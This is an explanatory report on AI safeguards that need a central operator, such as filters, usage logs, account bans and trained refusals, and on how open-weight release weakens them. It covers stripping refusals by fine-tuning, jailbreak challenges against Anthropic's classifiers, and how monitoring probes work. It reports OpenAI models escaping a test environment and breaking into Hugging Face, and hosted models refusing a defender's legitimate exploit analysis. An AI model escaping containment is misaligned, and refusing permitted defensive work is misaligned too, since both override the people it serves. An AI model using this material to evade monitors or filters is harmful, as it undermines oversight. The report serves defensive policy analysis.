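# AI safeguards that depend on central control, and what they mean for open AI development

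## Closed services, open-weight models and who can intervene

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, or to limit the harm it causes. Many of the safeguards in use in 2026 depend on central control. They work because a company runs the system on its own computers, where it can monitor users, deny some of them access, change the system quickly or switch it off. Other AI systems are released for anyone to download, run in private and alter. On those systems, these safeguards stop working, or work only if the user wants them to. Developers, legislators and researchers disagree about how far to rely on such safeguards, and about how that reliance disadvantages people who build and use open AI. Much of the disagreement stems from where a model runs and who can intervene there.

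### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file, which can be huge. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed, so its weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

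Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety. In refusal training, the model learns from examples of declining harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the weights, and more fine-tuning can remove it.

A classifier, also called a filter, is a separate model that runs beside the main model and labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. It protects people only if someone chooses to run it. Refusals don't depend on that choice, because the tendency to refuse is trained into the main model's weights and is included when they are copied.

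### One request, two routes

An engineer at a company that has been hacked might ask an AI model to explain a captured piece of attack code. The request is legitimate, but it looks much like one from somebody who wants to use the code.

The engineer may use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's or a partner's computers and which users reach through a website or programming interface (API). The provider controls who gets access and can require proof of identity. It can log each request and count it against a quota. A classifier may block the request, the model may refuse it, or a second classifier may block the answer. Afterwards, the provider can search its logs for patterns across weeks of use and close the account. It can also change the model or the filters the same day, and the change applies to every customer's next request. If the engineer uses an application that another firm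 has built on the API, that firm can also intervene, as can the cloud company that owns the machines.

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, most of these points of intervention are gone. The engineer downloads the file from a repository such as Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. The repository could refuse to serve the file, but once it is downloaded, the model runs on the company's own hardware and nobody outside sees the request. The developer may have supplied a filter with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable to release but trivial for the user to disable. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse, which the engineer can try to get around by rephrasing the request, retrying, or switching to a copy that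 somebody else has fine-tuned to comply.

Hugging Face used both closed and open-weight models in July 2026, after OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into its systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the company's staff first tried two hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. The staff then got the help they needed from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The episode shows how a central operator's caution can hinder a defender, though GLM-5.2 would have been just as unlikely to refuse an attacker who downloaded it.

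Many people use large open-weight models through a hosting company, because a 1.4-terabyte model does not fit on an office computer. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts this at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host can log, filter and ban like any other provider, but customers it turns away can take the same model to a competitor, or rent servers and run it themselves.

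### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range, and developers have released models at many points along it.

| Form of release | What the user gets | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted API | Answers, subject to approval and rules of use | Monitor, refuse, update, withdraw |
| Fine-tuning API | Answers, plus a customised version that stays on the provider's computers | The same, and vet the data used for fine-tuning |
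| Gated download | A copy of the weights, for approved applicants | Choose the first recipients; very little once one of them passes the file on |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, for anyone | Enforce the licence in court; publish a better version and hope people switch |
| Full open source | Weights, training code and information about the training data | The same, though outsiders can now also rebuild the model with changes |

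The biggest change is between the second row and the third, where the model file leaves the developer's servers. Even the second row is less secure than it looks. Casper and colleagues note that several of the published demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning APIs.

Licences impose some conditions on the holder of a downloaded model. The Kimi K3 licence permits use, modification and redistribution, but firms that sell access to the model above a certain scale need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Developers enforce licences through the courts, after a breach, and only against people they can find. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's terms prohibited.

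Few leading AI models are fully open source. In an August 2026 analysis of sixteen notable open releases, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that full open source is possible by publishing a national model's weights, data and training code. The last two rows still differ little in who can intervene, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

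A model can also move from a closed service to open weights. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it offered the model only through its API and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and other reports confirm that it met that date. For twelve days, Moonshot could do everything a host can do. Its last chance to shape every copy came before it released the weights, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used that chance to cut hacking material from the data.

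### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the fullest early argument for staying in the first two rows. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought that AI researchers worried about misuse were wrong to focus mostly on which information to publish and which to withhold. Model weights are information that people can copy and inspect, but they are also a tool that people can use without seeing how it is made. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in certain ways while withholding the information.

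Withholding information works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because no level of disclosure enables only the good ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. Publishers also cannot take information back once it is out, and recipients can pass it on.

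Structured access replaces selective publication with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. The argument for hosting depends on this second set, because any use control inside a model is only as good as the barrier against altering the model, and a user who never holds the file can't alter it. Shevlane considered ways to protect a model on the user's own machine, including encrypted weights and networks that break when someone fine-tunes them, but called the effort "an uphill struggle".

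An obvious objection to hosting is that it gives power to AI companies. Shevlane gave two replies. First, open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, so it does not put the technology under democratic control either. Second, wide availability often helps those who are already powerful. For example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. Both points are fair, but even if open release fails to spread a certain kind of power, it does not follow that hosting does. For that, Shevlane relied on a proposal that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access, not on how hosts behaved. Shevlane also conceded that hosting infrastructure might be too great a burden for academic laboratories and other small developers.

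### What the host can do and what the holder gains

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year, because it has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies they have. Casper and colleagues counted over three million downloads of that model a month.

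This permanence also benefits whoever holds a downloaded model, since a hosted model can change or disappear while a business depends on it. The holder can keep confidential data in-house, adapt the model to a narrow task, and run it offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Researchers can study a model's internals as well as its answers, as several groups did with DeepSeek's R1.

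Brookings argues that open-weight models are not inherently less secure, since anyone can examine them. This is true for finding faults in a model, but it does not address malicious users, who benefit from being able to examine and alter the model.

### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards at the host matter most if hosted models can do dangerous things that downloadable ones cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared their hacking abilities in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading downloadable models four to seven months behind hosted ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

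The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the networks had no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. A long network attack also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either version of Opus.

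AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the best hosted models' unusually large jump that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) partly answered that question by December. It found that Moonshot's model performed about as well as a hosted model from June on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap between open and hosted models had broadly held. Moonshot's cut to the hacking data had evidently not kept its model below that level. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

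The lag seems shorter for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level that the best public hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. The lag in hacking shrank in AISI's figures, but in Raschka's series Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, a shorter lag than for most flagship open-weight models since.

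Chinese companies lead in releasing open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the most capable. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released on 1 December. On 3 December it was 177 days behind the most capable hosted models, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi. France's Mistral also publishes weights. A rule that binds only American developers would therefore not cover the strongest open-weight models.

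### How much time hosting buys

Safeguards on a hosted model keep a dangerous capability from the public only until somebody publishes weights with the same capability. Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so hosting delayed public access to that level of hacking skill by about five months. AISI treats the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools without the safeguards. Five months is plenty of time for a software company to ship a patch, but very little for a hospital that has to replace old equipment.

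The interval is not fixed. Laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka notes, and defenders with early access to those models gain time that the published figures do not include. A competitor can shorten the interval by training a new model on a hosted model's answers, a practice that Shevlane listed among the threats to structured access. The interval depends most on developers who publish weights, and a host has no control over them. Releasing a model that is less capable than one people can already download adds little to what the public can do. If the new model is more capable than any open-weight model, the hosts' safeguards stop holding that capability back once it is released.

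## How to tell whether a safeguard needs a central operator

A central operator is any party that keeps the technical power to watch, change, refuse or stop the use of a system. It is usually the company that provides the model, but it can also be a cloud company or a chip maker. A safeguard is operator-dependent if, without such a party, it stops working or the user can switch it off. Developers rarely label their safeguards this way, so anyone judging a safeguard has to consider how it works and whom it has to stop.

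### Five questions about the mechanism

1. Where does it run? It may run on the provider's servers, on the user's own machine, in a chip, or at an outside institution such as a laboratory supplier. Some safeguards are part of the weights, and a few do all their work before release. Whatever runs on the provider's servers stays there when somebody downloads the model.

2. Who can switch it off? Casper and colleagues use a version of this question to decide which safeguards matter for open-weight models in particular. The safeguard has to apply to an open release, and users must not be able to disable it trivially. A user can delete a filter in a minute, whereas removing trained behaviour takes some skill and computing power.

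3. What secret, log or key must somebody hold? Spotting a pattern of misuse requires a record of many requests in one place. Some content marks, which are hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-made, need a secret key for detection. If the key leaks, people can use it to remove or forge the mark.

4. Does somebody have to update it after release? People keep finding new ways around a filter, so its maker has to keep changing it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that anyone will install the fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

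5. What happens if the operator disappears, or if someone orders it to act? This question is good at exposing hidden dependence. Suppose a user downloads a filter that fetches its list of forbidden topics from the developer's server every week. It looks self-contained, but the list goes stale if the developer closes, and a government that can put pressure on the developer can change the list for everyone.

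If the same outside party keeps coming up in the answers, the safeguard needs an operator. If the answers conflict, the safeguard's name may cover two mechanisms that need to be judged separately. For example, a provider can add a watermark while the model generates text, using code that runs alongside the model. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave that code out, so *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats such watermarks as inapplicable to open models. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, so that every copy of the model carries it.

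### Whom the safeguard must stop

Honest users who make mistakes don't want to remove a safeguard. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, call such mistakes reckless use and want policy to treat them separately from deliberate misuse. A filter that anyone could delete is still useful to a company that wants its customer-service bot to respond appropriately. But honest users can also break a safeguard without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safety training through seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the damage.

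Modest obstacles help against casual misusers, who want something harmful but give up if it takes much effort. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the removal of a model from a site such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, although motivated people can find a copy elsewhere.

A skilled and funded misuser can retrain the model, rent hardware and keep trying for months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes misusers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Technical skill runs from typing prompts to changing weights, and budgets run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The attributes need not go together, so a small extremist cell might have little money but plenty of knowledge and patience. Money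 may also matter less than it seems, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Developers are often vague about who might use their models to cause harm. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and some named a harm without saying who might cause it. DeepSeek and MiniMax have disclosed little about whom they consider a threat, although they publish their weights and so most need to decide this before release.

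Casual misusers can also benefit from the work of skilled ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. A safeguard stored in the weights therefore protects against casual misusers only until somebody skilled removes it and shares the altered copy. The largest models are a partial exception, because few people have the hardware to fine-tune or run them.

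### Twelve safeguards compared

The verdicts below apply to a copy of a model on the user's own machine. A hosting company that runs the model counts as a central operator.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason | Whom it still stops on a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's input and output filters | Needs an operator | They run on the provider's servers | Nobody |
| Usage logs | Needs an operator | Requests never reach the provider | Nobody |
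| Account bans | Needs an operator | There is no account to close | Nobody |
| Identity checks | Needs an operator | Somebody must stand between customer and model | Nobody |
| Rate limits | Needs an operator | Only the user's hardware sets a limit | Nobody |
| Model withdrawal | Needs an operator | Nobody can recall the copies | Nobody who already has one |
| Chip location checks | Needs an operator | Somebody must read the chip's reports and act on them | Nobody, if no one reads the reports |
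| Trained refusals | Weakened without one | They come with the weights, but fine-tuning removes them | Most honest users; casual misusers who find no altered copy |
| Content marks | Weakened without one | Users can skip some marks, and others fade when the model changes | Nobody directly; they identify output from people who leave them in |
| Training-data filtering | Works without one | Nothing remains to switch off | Honest users and many casual misusers; disputed for skilled ones |
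| Local guard models | Works without one, if the user keeps it | The user runs the filter and can delete it | Honest users and the least skilled misusers |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Works without one | DNA suppliers check orders, whichever model the customer used | People who must order from a supplier that checks |

Most of the safeguards that need an operator prompt little argument. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists most of them among the powers a developer loses over each downloaded copy. Chip location checks are unusual because the operator is a chip maker or a government. The checks could continue after a model's weights became public, but not after that operator stopped running them.

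DNA-synthesis screening also has a gatekeeper, the company that makes DNA to order. The screening still counts as working without an operator because that company controls the DNA, not the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such screening as a societal resilience measure, one that helps society withstand harm when safeguards on the AI itself fail.

### A clear case: account bans

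A ban clearly needs a central operator, because it depends on the provider in all five respects. The provider enforces bans through its account system, and only the provider can impose or lift them. It needs records of what each customer did and a way to recognise banned people who sign up again, and it has to keep the ban list current. If the provider closes, the bans end. While it is open, a government can order it to ban somebody or let somebody back in.

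Bans are not much use against honest mistakes, for which a warning would be enough. A casual misuser may give up after losing an account, but a skilled one can open another under a false name or switch to a downloadable model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the paper's prompts on dangerous biological topics. A ban therefore works best against someone who needs an ability that only the hosted model has.

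Sites that distribute models can also ban people. As Srikumar and colleagues note, bans depend on logins, so they work better on people who upload models than on people who download them.

### A disputed case: training-data filtering

Developers filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject before the model learns from them. Filtering ends before training begins, so there is nothing running for a user to switch off. Nobody has to hold a log or a key. The developer cannot correct copies already released, which is a drawback if the filter missed something, but the filter's effect lasts without updates. If the developer goes bankrupt, the model's knowledge does not change, and a court order can affect only the next model. On these five questions, filtering clearly works without an operator.

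The dispute is about whom data filtering stops. Honest users are safer with a model that never learned the dangerous material, but they also lose something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that filtering whole documents can remove too much good text. A casual misuser may not need to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a filtered model answered questions about biological threats effectively when given a relevant textbook or paper in its prompt. The misuser would still have to find the right text, and a model that knows nothing of the subject may be worse at helping find it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

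The evidence is mixed for skilled misusers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports joint research in which filtering was over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed the unwanted subject, in this case medical knowledge, during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone, in a test on a one-billion-parameter model.

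However, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, calls filtering an open research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), partly because a model that reasons well might infer what the filter removed. Filtering needs no central operator, but developers should not assume that it will hold against a capable team.

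### Where published classifications differ

The UK AI Security Institute sorts safeguards for open-weight models by form. Model-based safeguards change the model itself, scaffolding-based ones are separate tools released with it, and procedural ones are things people do, such as auditing a model or checking customers. The distinction between model-based and scaffolding-based safeguards helps predict which ones a user can easily remove. The procedural category is less useful for telling whether a safeguard needs a central operator, because it includes both audits before release, which need no operator afterwards, and customer checks, which need one for as long as they continue.

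Casper and colleagues instead group safeguards by stage of the model's life: training data, training methods, evaluation, staged deployment, and tracing models after release. Their test for inclusion excludes filters, and they also set aside customer checks and model withdrawal as non-technical. They include staged deployment, although it relies on the developer's control during the early stages. Srikumar and colleagues sort 15 measures by who should carry them out, from model providers to application developers.

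Tse and colleagues come closest to the test used here. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They took an existing risk framework and flagged the parts that assume the developer controls access. Customer checks, API filters and oversight of deployment all fail without that control. Tse and colleagues look to distribution platforms and later deployers to take over some of the work.

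Classifications of content filters can differ widely. Srikumar and colleagues list them under "durable model-level safeguards", while the UK AI Security Institute calls them trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Much of the difference comes from which user each has in mind, since an application developer who wants a filter will keep it. "Durable" is still a poor word for legislators to use, because it suggests that the filter would withstand someone trying to remove it.

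In 2024 Srikumar and colleagues wrote that putting content marks into a language model's weights was not technically feasible. Several research groups have since done it, but ordinary changes to a model damage the marks. In Zhao, Wu and Block's *MarkTune* (2025), detection fell from 96% to 75% after the model was compressed and to 58% after it was merged with another. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that every mark it tested weakened during fine-tuning, which is why the table rates marks as middling.

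Researchers also disagree about which safeguard matters most. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers picked out training-data curation and audits with full access to the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts access control first, because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later safeguards. That review concerns models of genes and proteins, which cannot infer a user's intent or refuse a request. Developers of such models have so far relied mainly on filtering training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2, for example, was trained on data that excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the developer has decided to publish the model's weights. Before that decision, the developer can still choose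 access control, and with it every safeguard in the table that needs the provider. After it, filtering and audits are among the few things the developer can still do that will matter once the weights are public.

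## Filters and usage monitoring run by the provider

A provider that hosts its model can filter a request when it arrives and again while the model answers, then review stored conversations later. The classifier that does the filtering has to work within a fraction of a second and from a single conversation, while an investigator may have a month of traffic to examine.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

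Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses filters it calls constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. A jailbreak that works only once would be of little use to somebody without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon, because they would need many detailed answers and could not tell which were wrong.

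The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what the classifier should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and what it should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifier would block much more content about harmless chemistry.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers in both categories. The researchers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless questions from contractors, then fine-tune language models to tell the two kinds of text apart. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

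The first version had two classifiers. One scored the request. The other scored the answer again after every token, predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as the model produced it.

### Attacks, wrongful refusals and cost

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single approach that worked on all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

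One apparent success came from a software error, not a failure of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues explain that the error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer, so the safeguard also depends on how well the provider connects the classifier to the system.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Adding the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86%, with only the model's own training to stop them, to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

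The system did worse in a public challenge in February 2025. It held for five days, but then four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them to block the attacks it found. Part of a hosted filter's strength therefore comes from the staff who maintain it.

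### The second generation

The first version scored requests and answers separately, and testers found attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead used an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they added a check that runs first and uses much less.

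That check is a linear probe. While a model generates text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

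If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

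Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. A "serious breach" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious breaches found | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
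| Exchange classifier alone | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new classifiers clearly need much less computing than the first version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single serious breach in 198,000 attempts. The first version's rate would have produced about four, so the difference could partly be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

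Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt first version in the table refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of that fall does not come from the new design.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model less capable. Under two attacks on the first version, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the wide gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

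### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When its classifiers flag a request, a provider can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. It did the same for apparent attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Mythos 5, which is for approved organisations, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

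Anthropic has since adjusted the routing so that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user did not write it. Users see a notice when the model changes. Developers who use the API must turn switching on themselves, and until they do, flagged requests stop.

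Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to flag requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. With it, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches material that was never dangerous. The margin was wider than at any earlier launch, and it made the model noticeably less useful for some work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

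The provider can make its filters stricter or looser after release, and Anthropic has done both with Fable without users having to install anything. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's hacking safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. In August, it loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

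### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests when misuse is rare. As an illustration, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
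| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,095 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are correct, or 0.9%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common harmful requests were. A filter that caught every harmful request would add only five correct flags. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5,000 harmless requests flagged, and fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

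How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. Ten thousand slightly worse answers in 10 million may be acceptable if that stops 95 dangerous ones, but 10,000 bans would not be. Having a person check every flag would take about 840 hours, at five minutes each.

Monitoring accounts instead of single requests can help a great deal. Suppose the same 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts, each sending 100, and five accounts send all the harmful ones. A provider that investigated only accounts with three or more flags would investigate all five and, if false alarms fell at random, about 15 innocent accounts. One investigation in four would find real misuse.

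False alarms mostly affect people whose work resembles misuse, such as security analysts and virologists, who may trigger a filter many times a day. Counting flags by account makes these people look more suspicious, and the provider needs information about the customer or the context to clear them.

### Why Anthropic began storing business customers' data

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing them. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic ended that option and required 30 days' storage, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

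Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores data because espionage campaigns, data-extortion campaigns and repeated attempts to get past the filters may show up only across many requests. Automated systems examine the stored data. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a conversation has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

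Cloud companies had to enforce the rule too. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says customers must choose a setting that allows data to be stored and shared with the model's provider before they can use certain models, including Fable 5.

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make such storage difficult, and keeping a month of conversations increases what a thief could steal. In August 2026 OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related conversations and report the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff do not see the content, even after a flag, unless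 the customer chooses to share it.

Anthropic announced something similar in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that business customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse it. The 30-day retention rule remains the default, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the change as a reversal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to Fable 5.2, released in November, but allows eligible organisations zero retention for a limited time until the new system is ready.

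The two systems differ in who learns of a problem. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee, but it would be a poor way to catch a customer that was itself misusing the model. OpenAI also receives a limited signal, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. In both systems the provider still runs the detection, so moving the data does not remove the central operator. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse the filters miss but the stored data reveals, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is the right period.

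### Patterns across accounts, and bans

Comparing accounts can help a provider detect distillation that a filter would probably miss, since each request may be an ordinary question about programming. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, which matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also attributed over 13 million exchanges to another Chinese developer, MiniMax, and detected that campaign while it was still going on.

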